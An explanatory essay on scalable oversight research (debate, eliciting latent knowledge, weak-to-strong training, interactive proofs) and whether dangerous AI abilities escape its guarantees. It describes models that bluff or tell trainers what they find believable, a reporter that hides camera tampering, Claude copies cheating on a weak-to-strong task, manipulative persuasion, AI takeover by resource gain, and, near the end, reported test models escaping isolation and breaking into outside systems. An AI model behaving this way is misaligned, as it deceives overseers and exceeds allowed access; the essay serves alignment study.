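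They also proved that the protocol is *instance-optimal*, meaning that no other protocol can do substantially better on any particular argument, not just on the hardest ones. If an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every claim it splits, over d rounds, any method that is right 99% of the time needs at least 0.98 × ρᵈ answers from the human oracle, which is 239 for the example above. This minimum exists because a checker who asks fewer questions will usually miss some set of answers that would change the conclusion. It includes answers that the challenger predicts for itself, so leaving more of the work to the AI doesn't reduce it.

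The tolerance for errors that lets Chen and colleagues spot-check a single AI is a special case of low sensitivity. If a conclusion survives errors in 1% of the answers it rests on, its sensitivity is at most 100. But arguments that a few errors could overturn remain uncovered, including narrow majorities and long chains in which every step must hold. With five rounds and 100 subclaims per round that must all be true, ρᵈ is 10¹⁰, which is the number of judgements in the whole tree.

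The proof of optimality treats human judgement as a black box, and Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could open it. They see more hope in using the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the proposer. In their protocol, the challenger uses only the structure of the argument and no knowledge of the subject.

### From what people can check to what an AI can find

That unused knowledge can determine whether a debate exposes a false claim. Suppose two pairs of AIs debate the same false claim, and the argument for it has 10¹² steps and one flaw. The challenger in one pair understands the subject in a way that matches the argument, so it can always tell which half of the remaining steps contains the flaw. It reaches the flaw in 40 choices, because 2⁴⁰ is slightly more than 10¹². The challenger in the other pair has to guess which half to choose each time, so its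 chance of reaching the flaw in 40 choices is about one in a trillion.

People could judge every step equally well in both debates, so the in-principle limit as researchers first stated it does not distinguish between them. Yet only the first debate gives a trustworthy verdict. For debate, the limit therefore needs a second condition, that the AI can find the flaw in an argument with a reasonable amount of computation. Humans must still be able to check the argument, because finding a flaw achieves nothing if no person can recognise it.

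The new condition is harder to apply. Whether a person could judge each step depends on the task and on people, but an AI's ability to find a flaw may change from one model to the next. Overseers also need evidence that the challenger would have found a flaw if there had been one. Without it, when the challenger finds nothing, they can't tell whether the argument is sound or the challenger couldn't search it.

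A short argument meets the condition because the AIs can write it out and check all of it. A stable one meets it because a false conclusion would require many errors, and random checks would soon find one. For a long, fragile argument, the challenger needs insight into where the errors are. Barnes and Christiano expect many important decisions to depend on arguments of this type. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more hopeful about fields like science and law, where conclusions often rest on many separate pieces of evidence. Neither group has measured how often an AI's most useful conclusions have stable arguments behind them.

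## What happens to knowledge that no checkable argument reaches?

People know some things by working through steps and others from experience. Someone who knows that 53 × 61 is 3,233 can show the multiplication. An experienced programmer may expect a new program to be hard to maintain based only on a feeling built up over many earlier projects. That feeling may be well founded even if the programmer can't justify it to someone who has never written a program.

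Debate and amplification are designed for knowledge that comes in steps, while modern AI gets most of its abilities by learning from data. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's advantage over people probably lies more in facts it has learned about the world than in computation. One of their examples is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The general version of this problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works. AlphaFold probably does well because it has learned what natural proteins are like.

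### What Alice says and what Alice thinks

Christiano calls information *inaccessible* if a model has it but people have no reliable way to get it out. For example, developers can train a model to predict what Alice will say next by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking. But nobody can check a claim about her thoughts, so developers can't train the model in the same way to report them.

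Christiano's definition starts from two ways for information to become accessible:

- *Checking:* people can check a claim themselves, with the help of other accessible information if they need it.
- *Transfer:* the simplest model that provides some accessible information also provides something else correctly. For example, if the simplest way to predict the next day is to simulate the physics, the same simulation may also predict the next month.

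Accessible information is the smallest set closed under checking and transfer. It contains everything people can check unaided, everything that transfers from that, everything they can then check using the results, and so on. Whatever else the model knows is inaccessible.

Beyond simple observation, people can use randomised experiments to test claims about what Alice would do in any situation they can create, but not in others. Transfer is less dependable, and Christiano did not know whether it would make long-term predictions accessible. One reader objected that correct transfer is little use unless people know it is correct, since a wrong answer might look the same.

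Christiano doubted that transfer would reveal Alice's thoughts. A model that represents them still needs some way to put them into words, and training it to predict her speech does not reward developing one.

### Three models that predict equally well

Suppose developers also want to know whether Alice is actually happy. Christiano compares three models that are equally good at predicting what she will say:

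| Model | How it answers "Is Alice actually happy?" |
|---|---|
| Prediction-only model | It has no useful answer |
| Honest model | It reports what its own picture of Alice's mind implies |
| Instrumental policy | It gives the answer that its trainers will find most believable |

Developers can easily rule out the prediction-only model by rewarding answers that are plausible and consistent with each other. The instrumental policy is harder to rule out, because it follows this rule:

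answer to x = the y that minimises L(x, y)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, and L(x, y) is the penalty the trainers would give that answer. If the model can predict the penalties accurately, no other model can score better. The honest model can at best match its score, and does worse whenever the truth looks wrong to the trainers.

*Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of a model that predicts Bob will refuse ice cream. The model's real reason is that Bob refuses it every third day and today is one of those days. Trainers might prefer to hear that Bob refuses ice cream on cold days and that today is cold.

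The instrumental policy may also be simpler, because it can reuse the model's existing machinery for predicting people to predict what the trainers will accept. An honest policy needs extra machinery to translate the model's picture of Alice's mind into words. A weak model would predict the trainers badly, so the problem should get worse as models improve.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a simple case in which training rewards claims that nobody checks. In one task, a model must say whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must also supply an input that makes the program fail, and it gets a reward r if the program does fail on that input. If it answers "correct", it gets a reward b without any check.

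Suppose the model finds a working input for a buggy program with probability p. Honesty then gets an average reward of p × r, while bluffing always gets b. If p is 0.7 and r is 1, honesty gets more reward when b is 0.6, and bluffing gets more when b is 0.8. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Honesty never collapsed in a run that started with p × r above b. Some runs that started with p × r slightly below b also stayed honest, because the models got better at finding evidence before bluffing took over.

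The models kept their knowledge when they learned to bluff. In another task, models had to say whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules, and ten of them learned to claim that almost everything did. Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the original model's internal activity. Given one statement that followed and one that did not, the same classifier still identified which one followed 92–99% of the time in the bluffing models. However, they had fitted it on puzzles whose answers they knew, and developers have no such examples for inaccessible information.

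### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this difficulty into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and another part searches for actions that lead to a good-looking video. Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge only the video.

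The search might find actions that let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. The video would look perfect, but the AI could not have predicted it without somehow taking the tampering into account, so in some sense it knows the diamond has gone. The problem is how to train it to say so when people ask.

More cameras might help for a while. Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, because a capable enough AI might find a plan that fools every camera, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

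A natural approach is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. Developers could train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. The training could produce either of these reporters:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms.
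- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

These reporters give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so they do equally well in training. They disagree when the tampering is good enough to fool people. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator has an advantage, because it reproduces them.

Developers could try to favour the direct translator by penalising complicated reporters. Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, to show how this could backfire. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only rough counts of cells and think in terms of moving objects. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so it needs about twice as much description for objects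 with twice as many cells. The human simulator only has to store how people expect objects to behave, and the length of that description grows more slowly with object size. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler. It may also be faster, so penalising computing time could fail too.

These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they wanted a training method that works even in the worst case.

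### Questions that people already understand

Solving this problem would remove part of the in-principle limit. People could trust an AI's truthful report that the diamond is gone, even if it came with no argument and they could never follow how the AI reached it.

But people would still have to understand the question. Christiano and colleagues aim only for "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that already make sense to people and would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what had happened. They do not require the AI to explain new concepts, so knowledge that doesn't fit into human terms stays out of reach, and they accept that people may have no way to ask about some important events.

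In one of their examples, tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when someone asks him to pick a number from 1 to 10. People expect no explanation for his choice beyond chance, so the researchers would accept "it was random" from the AI. When someone asks for the capital of France, the machines make him say "Paris". The AI must not claim that Bob answered because he learned this in school, since people have a definite idea of what remembering is and what happened in Bob's brain doesn't fit it. The AI does not have to describe the machines, but it must not give the ordinary explanation when that explanation is false.

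Christiano and colleagues think narrow elicitation could be enough for safety. If AI can keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hardest questions to their future selves. In a rough formalization, a person uses the AI's answers to choose the possible tomorrow self they would most trust. That self chooses a later one in the same way, and so on. The last self in the chain judges what the AI should do today.

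For example, someone today can see that they would rather be the version of themselves that has eaten than the one that has missed a meal, but only a much later version might understand enough to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally. The researchers recognise that, under this plan, people's development could go wrong in a vast number of ways without ever looking wrong to them. Narrow questions offer the least protection against this, because each step might seem normal in terms people understand.

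### Does good behaviour carry over?

In 2023 Burns and colleagues introduced a way to test whether training on flawed human judgements can produce a model that is better than its judges. In *weak-to-strong* training, a weak model stands in for the human overseers. It labels a set of examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. If the stronger model simply learns to predict the weak model's labels, it repeats the weak model's mistakes, like the human simulator. If it mainly learns from the labels which of its existing abilities to use, it may do better than the weak model.

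Researchers measure success by how much of the gap in performance the student closes:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Students outperformed their teachers but avoided only some of the teachers' errors, as Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) point out when summarising this work in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students still do worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confident mistakes by the teacher can do far more damage when the new examples differ from the old ones. Uncheckable questions may well differ from checkable ones in this way.

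Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports much better results on one task. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 on the same problem in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

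Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe one of these methods in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. It recovered 0.78 of the gap on the original task by comparing the teacher's labels with the strong model's own predictions before training, and relying more on the strong model where the teacher was likely to be wrong. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production system, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The model's own predictions were too weak to correct the labels, though the researchers suspect they could have found a better way to elicit them.

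The experiment also differed from real oversight because the copies of Claude could submit as many attempts as they liked and have each one scored against a hidden set of correct answers. Overseers who want inaccessible information have no such answers to guide their search. Even with this feedback, some copies cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the strong model choose it without using the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts.

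Harris and colleagues tried telling the model how good its judges are. Each training example comes with a description of the judge, and after training, developers describe a better judge than any the model has encountered. In one experiment, a model marked sums of one-digit numbers as right or wrong, and the judges rewarded it to varying degrees for agreeing with wrong answers. When the researchers described a judge who could not be swayed, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. The method failed in three of the nine runs. In another experiment, with politically biased articles, it raised a measure of even-handedness from 50% to 65%, but the model had scored 82% before any biased training.

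These experiments show that a model can sometimes do better than the feedback it receives. In each, researchers could confirm this only because they had an independent standard to compare the model with.

### Notes that a person could use

Neural networks might draw the wrong lesson from good data. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano proposed using human judgement to decide which lessons they should draw. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes the aim as giving the system the right "prior", meaning the right assumptions about what is plausible before it sees any data.

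The AI writes notes on what it has learned, and people use the notes to make predictions. Training looks for the notes z that make this total as large as possible:

log P(z) + log P(y₁ | x₁, z) + log P(y₂ | x₂, z) + …

- P(z) is how plausible people find the notes before they see the data.
- xᵢ is a past question, and yᵢ is its known answer.
- P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that someone using the notes would give to the right answer.

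People then use the best notes to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate them so that it can answer many more.

Suppose an AI learns to detect lung disease from scans, and all the scans of sick patients come from a hospital whose machine leaves a mark in the corner. A network could learn to look for the mark and then fail at every other hospital. Notes to look for the mark and notes to look for a ragged shadow might predict the old scans equally well. If people find the shadow rule 1,000 times as plausible, its total is higher by log 1,000, so the AI chooses that rule.

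The notes have to contain real knowledge, because people rely on them to make the predictions. This is an advantage over asking a network to explain its own predictions, where nothing forces the explanation to match the network's reasoning.

The notes could be far too long for one person to read, so people would need AI help to use them, or even to judge how plausible they are. Splitting this judgement into parts may not work, since the plausibility of one part can depend on all the others. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes calls the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm. A comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that it may need large safety margins or something like a solution to the diamond problem, so that the AI acts only on knowledge that people can interpret.

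Notes could capture an intuition made of thousands of small clues, as long as people could understand each clue, but not a concept that people are unable to use.

### Checking a claim without following the reasoning

In mathematics, people can already trust a result whose proof nobody understands. A computer can check a proof written in Lean wherever its ideas came from, and could do so for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis if someone found one. But someone first has to write the claim in a formal language, and the formal version may not match what people meant. For example, a programmer who wants proof that a program sorts lists might ask only for proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. Nobody knows how to write other claims, such as "Alice is happy", in Lean at all.

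*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers claims that a person can test in small pieces. Suppose an AI says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every condition the schedule must meet, such as that a particular speaker's sessions do not overlap, and checks some of them at random. The organiser doesn't need to know how the AI produced the schedule.

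Their theory uses four numbers:

- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly.
- c is the lowest probability that the reviewer carries out a check correctly.
- a is the lowest probability that an honest AI gives an adequate answer to the reviewer's question.
- δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that the reviewer is willing to take.

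A false claim passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by this bound after every pass. The reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out first.

Zhang and colleagues proved two main theorems about this procedure. If the claim is false, the reviewer accepts it with probability at most δ, whatever the AI does. If the claim is true, the AI is honest and K passes are enough to reach the target in time, the reviewer accepts it with probability at least (a × c)ᴷ. (This assumes that a and c are the same in every round, but the theorem also covers cases where they vary.)

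Longer reviews catch more false claims but give true ones more chances to fail. Zhang and colleagues showed that if the checks stay the same, the review lengths that meet a target for each kind of error form an unbroken range. In one of their examples, any length from 2 to 11 checks meets both targets, but in other cases no length does.

The procedure works well when each check is powerful. Suppose an AI claims that the product of two large matrices, A and B, is C. The reviewer picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. Under the paper's assumptions about human reliability, a reviewer who runs five such checks accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time. Doing the whole multiplication by hand with the same total effort gives bounds of 6.2% and 93.8%. If the targets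 are at most 5% and at least 90%, only the five checks are guaranteed to meet both. In general, splitting a review helps only if the small checks are easy enough to make up for the extra chances to fail and the reduced effort spent on each.

The guarantees are much weaker if a single check is unlikely to find the problem. If one of 100 requirements is broken, a random check finds it only 1% of the time. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly and tolerates a 5% risk of accepting a bad schedule, the schedule has to pass 332 checks. The guaranteed probability of accepting a good schedule is then less than one in a trillion, even if the AI always answers adequately.

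Nobody has tested the procedure with human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI questioned another without following the procedure's rules. On a set of very hard exam questions, the reviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers unchanged, but only 25% of its right ones. So questioning an AI is not enough if the questions have no known chance of exposing an error.

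The main obstacle for inaccessible information is that the procedure needs a reliable value for q, which has to come from the structure of the task. People can list everything a schedule must satisfy, but they have no such list for Alice's happiness. Zhang and colleagues exclude tasks whose evidence is unavailable, and say that their procedure does not elicit latent knowledge.

### Learning from a judge's verdicts

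Earlier proofs about debate assume that the AIs already know how the judge will respond to any argument. Lechner and colleagues ask whether AIs could learn both this and the right answers from the judge's verdicts alone. In each round, the proposer gives a yes-or-no answer to a new question, the two AIs exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict, but nobody tells the AIs the correct answer.

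In this theory, a judge *validates* a set of answers if the answer in the set is the only one that the proposer can successfully defend on each question. For a debate with one argument p and one reply r, this means that for every question x there is exactly one answer y such that:

some p exists for which v(x, p, r) = y for every r

Here v(x, p, r) is the judge's verdict. In longer debates, "some p" and "every r" alternate, as in the original theory of debate. The AIs know a set V of possible judges but not which one is real.

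Lechner and colleagues first suppose that the AIs cooperate to find the truth. They define the *debate learning dimension* of V using trees that map out how the debates could go. A tree branches for every move the AIs could make and fixes the judge's verdict and the next question after each one. For debates of length n, the dimension is:

DLdim(V, n) = the largest value, over all trees, of min over q of (max over h of m(h, q))

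- q is a path through the tree, which represents one possible history of debates.
- h is a set of answers validated by some judge in V whose verdicts would match that history.
- m(h, q) is the number of mistakes the AIs have made on that path if h is correct.

The main theorem is that this dimension equals the smallest limit on mistakes that cooperating AIs can guarantee without using randomness. If the dimension is infinite, they can't guarantee any limit.

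AIs that compete may learn much less. In one example, the judge faces the same question every time, and the proposer has two possible arguments. The strong argument leads to the right verdict whatever the opponent replies. If the proposer uses the weak one, the judge adopts the opponent's answer. The proposer starts at random and changes its approach only after losing.

If the opponent always agrees with the proposer, the proposer never loses when it gives a wrong answer with the weak argument. It starts that way a quarter of the time, so it makes at least 250 mistakes on average in 1,000 debates. This opponent still counts as optimal if judged only by how many debates it loses in the worst case, because in the worst case the proposer is always right and no opponent could beat it.

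Lechner and colleagues therefore propose to judge the opponent by its *regret*, which counts only the losses it could have avoided. In the example, this reduces the average number of mistakes to at most 1.5, however many debates there are. But they found another case where competing AIs that minimise their worst-case regret can get half of all answers wrong, while cooperating AIs make at most one mistake.

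Each error by the judge can lead to many mistakes by the AIs. For any dimension d, there are sets of judges for which k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes at least proportional to k × d. Cooperating AIs can keep the average number below 16 × k × d, which matches that lower bound up to a constant factor. If d is 10 and the judge gets 100 out of 10,000 verdicts wrong, the AIs could make around 1,000 mistakes, up to a constant factor. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, with 1% of the labels wrong, the error rate would eventually approach 1%.

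The theory accounts for learning from data, but it still requires every correct answer to have a defence that the judge would accept. The programmer's hunch about which programs will be hard to maintain might not have one. If an AI had learned to make equally good predictions, but the judge found the arguments for the wrong answer more convincing, training on the judge's verdicts would teach the AI to give the wrong answer.

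## Are the dangerous abilities outside every guarantee?

An AI may act on knowledge that it could never defend to a judge. Shlegeris and Christiano have both worried that the most capable AI will work this way. As an argument, the worry has four premises:

1. Schemes like debate and amplification guarantee honest behaviour only on tasks within the in-principle limit.
2. The most capable AI will do some of its work outside the limit.
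3. Someone will build or use that AI even though no guarantee covers it.
4. The worst dangers come from work outside the limit.

If all four premises are true, the guarantees are missing where people need them most. Premise 1 only restates what the theorems cover. The dispute is about how much capability lies outside the limit, whether developers would give up that capability, and whether the danger lies there too.

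### How much capability would people give up?

In 2021 Shlegeris drew the problem as a bar chart of capability. The tallest bar is the unaligned benchmark, the AI developers get by training on whatever makes it most generally capable. They don't know how it thinks, and they can point it at only some goals. The bar for what people can do with AI help through amplification is shorter, because their reasoning has to consist of parts that people understand.

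Shlegeris added some height to the shorter bar in case good behaviour carries over from tasks these people can judge to tasks they can't. He calls this *empirical generalization*, because it depends on how neural networks happen to learn and nobody can prove it in advance. He also took some height away, because developers rarely achieve everything a method could in theory. For example, if the only way to make powerful AI were to simulate evolution, overseers might have no way to guide the training.

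Researchers disagree about how tall these bars are. Those who expect good behaviour to generalize think the main job is applying known methods. The most pessimistic expect little from either amplification or generalization, so they think even applying the methods perfectly would leave people with AI that is weak or unsafe. Shlegeris saw about a 30% chance that, before developers build human-level AI, someone would find a scheme that clearly solves most of the current problems. Shah's estimate was about 20% if the scheme could not rely on empirical generalization.

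Shah was more hopeful about AI without a guarantee, because it might misbehave only in a few strange situations that never arise. A reader objected that advanced AI would do its most valuable work in situations unlike any in its training. Shah agreed that such AI would create unusual situations, but saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure in them.

Another reader objected to the chart itself, because an AI that stops making paperclips when people tell it to will always make fewer than one that ignores them. Alignment is therefore meant to produce part of the gap. A safe AI has to be good enough that people choose it over an unsafe one, but it doesn't have to match the benchmark at everything.

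Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this *performance competitiveness*. A proposal has it if the finished AI could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. He distinguishes it from *training competitiveness*, which a proposal has if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. A proposal that produces excellent AI at 100 times the usual cost would have performance competitiveness but lack training competitiveness.

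By this standard, some gaps in ability don't matter much. Hubinger thought that an AI trained to imitate people would probably be competitive at general decision-making but not at fine motor control, which is acceptable if most of the demand is for decision-making. But amplification would not be performance competitive if important tasks required flashes of insight that no tree of people could reproduce.

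He also explains that safety researchers should care about competitiveness because building nothing, though safe in itself, doesn't stop anyone else from building something dangerous. A safe AI has to reduce the overall risk, for instance by showing others how to build safe AI or by helping with alignment research.

### Why danger may require less than safety

Christiano frames the worry as competition between AIs. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might begin by earning money and buying computers. An aligned AI could copy this strategy and hand the money and computers to people, who could decide later what to do with them. Christiano calls this *strategy-stealing*. If people can copy every strategy without falling behind in the short term, unaligned AI has no lasting advantage.

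However, people must also be able to recognise the right version of the strategy. They may have no way to tell which plan leads to a good future for them, while an AI can easily tell which plan leads to more paperclips. Christiano gives three conditions under which this becomes dangerous:

- People care about inaccessible information.
- An AI that uses this information has an advantage over one that doesn't.
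- Some AIs can use it to pursue long-term goals that conflict with human flourishing.

If only the first two hold, people merely miss an opportunity. If the third also holds, missing it is dangerous, because AIs with other goals could take control of most resources.

The first condition would fail if people cared only about something easy to check. Someone who wanted only a long life, and could check predictions of their life expectancy, could ask an AI how to live longer. Christiano doubts that any checkable quantity captures everything people care about.

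To illustrate the second condition, Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, giving two groups of customers different versions of a product and comparing some number. A change that adds $2 million in sales but destroys $5 million of goodwill would pass the test. Over time the company would use up everything it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its research would stall, and it would struggle to hire anyone. He fears that people who rely on measurable substitutes would lose to AIs that consider the whole situation, just as this company would lose to its competitors. Rivals could also exploit the weakness by offering deals with visible gains and hidden losses.

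The third condition is easier to meet than it looks. AI can help people flourish only if one particular quantity is accessible, namely how well things are going for them, whereas it can be dangerous if *any* long-term goal that rewards gaining influence is accessible. Suppose that human flourishing and 1,000 of these other goals each have an independent 1% chance of being accessible. The chance that at least one of the others is accessible is then more than 99.99%. Real goals are not independent, so this example exaggerates the difference, but it shows why at least one dangerous goal is more likely to be accessible than flourishing is.

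An accessible goal can lead to disaster only if someone builds an AI that pursues it, deliberately or by accident. Christiano left open how likely that was and how much damage it would do. Shah suggested that AI might inherit people's ability to reason reliably for a long time. In that case, the danger would come mainly from an AI that reasons well about the wrong goal, and less from information that people can't reach.

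One reader suggested that a person's ability to pursue a wide range of goals might be easier to reach than flourishing. Having more money increases this ability almost whatever the person wants. But nobody can observe it directly either. Christiano thought access to it would be progress, though it leaves out people's safety and whether their thinking stays sound.

Another reader expected an AI trained by amplification to be at a disadvantage even if researchers solved the problem of inaccessible information. A paperclip-making AI can reason directly about paperclips, while an AI trained by amplification has the extra step of reasoning about what people would conclude. Christiano himself thought it unlikely that amplification or debate would be enough without further ideas, although in 2020 he still considered amplification the best concrete plan available.

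### Four abilities

The argument treats dangerous abilities as if they were all alike, but some are much easier to oversee than others.

When an AI writes software, people can read it, test it, and sometimes prove in Lean that it does what they want before it runs on a real system. Doubly-efficient debate suits this work well because a reviewer can settle a dispute about a single line. The main gap is that there may be no short argument showing that a program has no security holes.

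The most alarming software skill of today's AI is breaking into computers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called Astra the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Experts can check whether a break-in works, so the ability is within the in-principle limit, but it is still dangerous. A guarantee that the AI answers honestly about security flaws would not stop it, or the person using it, from exploiting them. Overseers would also have to judge its actions before it carries them out.

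**Persuading people.** Before an AI sends a message, people can check whether its claims are true, and debate could help. They can also test the message on volunteers. If 46% of those who read it support a policy, compared with 40% of those who didn't, it probably persuaded some of them. But the experiment doesn't show whether the message gave them good reasons or manipulated them. Chatbots can also change people's minds for the better. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to one led people to question conspiracy theories (Fortune, 2025).

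Persuasion is a particular problem for debate and amplification because both rely on human judgement, which a manipulative AI would attack. Neither guarantees that the judge will still have sound standards after hearing the arguments. Developers may not be prioritizing this problem. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk.

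Even an expert often can't tell from a newly designed molecule's structure what it will do in the body. But chemists can make it, and researchers can test it on cells, animals and volunteers before doctors prescribe it. Debate could cover the arguments about existing studies, and laboratory results could settle some of the disputed steps.

Trials have limits too. If none of 3,000 volunteers suffers a certain side effect, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), so about 1,000 in a million patients could suffer it. Drugs designed by people have the same problem, but an AI that wanted to do harm could choose a molecule whose effects appear only after the trial has ended. A reliable way to make the AI report what it expects the molecule to do would cover this case, but nobody has one. This is a small example of Christiano's asymmetry, since a safe drug must have no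 serious harmful effects and a single such effect is enough to make a poison.

**Planning over years.** People can understand many steps in a long plan, such as hiring staff or signing a contract, and can check its forecasts for next month. But they can't tell whether the whole plan works until the end. A developer who wanted to train an AI on the results of five-year plans starting today would have to wait until late 2031 for the first results.

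Amplification covers this work only as far as people can divide it up, and debate covers it only as far as someone can defend the plan step by step. Christiano suggested asking a shorter-term question, such as which plan would leave people in a good position next year. But the answer may depend on facts that are just as hard to check, including which technologies will be valuable and whether someone is manipulating the people asking.

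The argument is therefore wrong about hacking, where people can recognise the dangerous result, and only partly right about molecules. It is most convincing for manipulation and long-term planning. An AI would probably need both to take control from people gradually.

### Judging the result without following the method

People often judge results they couldn't have produced. A patient can tell that an operation cured their pain without knowing how the surgeon did it. Christiano and colleagues argue that judging results may be enough to oversee even AI whose plans nobody can follow, provided the AI reports truthfully whether the diamond would still be there.

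The same goes for more important matters, such as whether people are alive and well. Unclear cases are not much of a problem, because if it is hard to say whether people are still healthy, something has already gone wrong. The AI has to be honest about why people *look* healthy, because the camera might, for example, be showing a film or actors.

This is also a reply to the worry about strategy-stealing. An aligned AI would only need to keep people safe, gain resources and influence for them, and let them decide later how to use both, so it would not need to know what they will want in the distant future. If no AI can gain lasting influence, the aligned one doesn't have to either. The argument assumes that the aligned AI is as capable as its rivals, and that keeping people safe and fairly happy doesn't slow it down much.

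A plan can also harm people without producing any result they would object to at the time. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips. Five years later, a person who saw it decides to spend their life making paperclips. They can look back and find nothing wrong with how they reached the decision.

The proposed remedy is to compare what happened with what could easily have happened instead. Suppose the person could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements and had no preference among them. If only one leads them to love paperclips, the AI should give that conclusion very little weight, because in the other 999 cases they would have found it absurd. The AI can do this without detecting the manipulation or explaining how it works, but it has to predict what would have happened in each case, including cases in which an opponent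 had acted differently. The researchers don't know whether people could get reliable answers to such questions.

The whole reply also depends on the AI honestly reporting what it knows. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method could ensure this in the worst case. The reply gives good reason to think that people could oversee some work outside the limit, but nobody can yet base a guarantee on it.

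### Refusing what nobody understands

Overseers could instead apply Dai's suggestion for HCH and reject any plan they can't understand within their budget, even if it might be good. They wouldn't need to know whether the plan is harmful.

How much people lose by using only plans they understand depends on the competition. Suppose an AI proposes 99 plans, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and people understand nine of them. If those nine are neither better nor worse than the rest, the best of them is worth 90 on average, compared with 99 for the best of all 99. People who only want a good plan lose little. But a rival willing to use any of the 99 will have a better plan ten times out of eleven. The loss is greater if the plans people can understand are usually weaker, as Shlegeris expects.

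Christiano and colleagues considered not building AI that chooses incomprehensible plans, but they worried that if such AI works very well, someone will have a strong incentive to build it and may deploy it despite serious risks. One company's carelessness could also weaken another's standards. Fortune reports that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

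Even much milder precautions have downsides. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing power for OpenAI's safety monitoring at 20% during development, and expects customers to wait longer for new models. These downsides come from monitoring what models do, and refusing to use their best work would probably have much larger ones.

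Refusal would be easier to sustain if every developer had to refuse. OpenAI has said it will argue for compatible international rules on when AI development should slow or stop, even at the expense of progress in capabilities. Under such an agreement, a developer that refused would be at less of a disadvantage, because no rival could accept everything.

### Early dangers that people can understand

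The argument also assumes that the worst dangers come from abilities beyond human understanding. Shlegeris expects much of the danger to come earlier, from AI that is not much smarter than people, and the serious incidents of 2026 fit his view better. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models escaped from isolation during internal tests of their hacking skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

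Investigators could establish what the models had done, and anyone can see why it was wrong. eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models gained access to real organisations during tests. None of these incidents required ideas that people can't grasp.

But people understood the break-in only afterwards. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities, and the controls meant to isolate them failed. An action can be well within the in-principle limit and still do damage before anyone looks at it. A scheme like debate could help only if the developer used it to check such actions in time. Whatever the limit excludes, the guarantees are missing for now mainly because no leading company is known to apply them.

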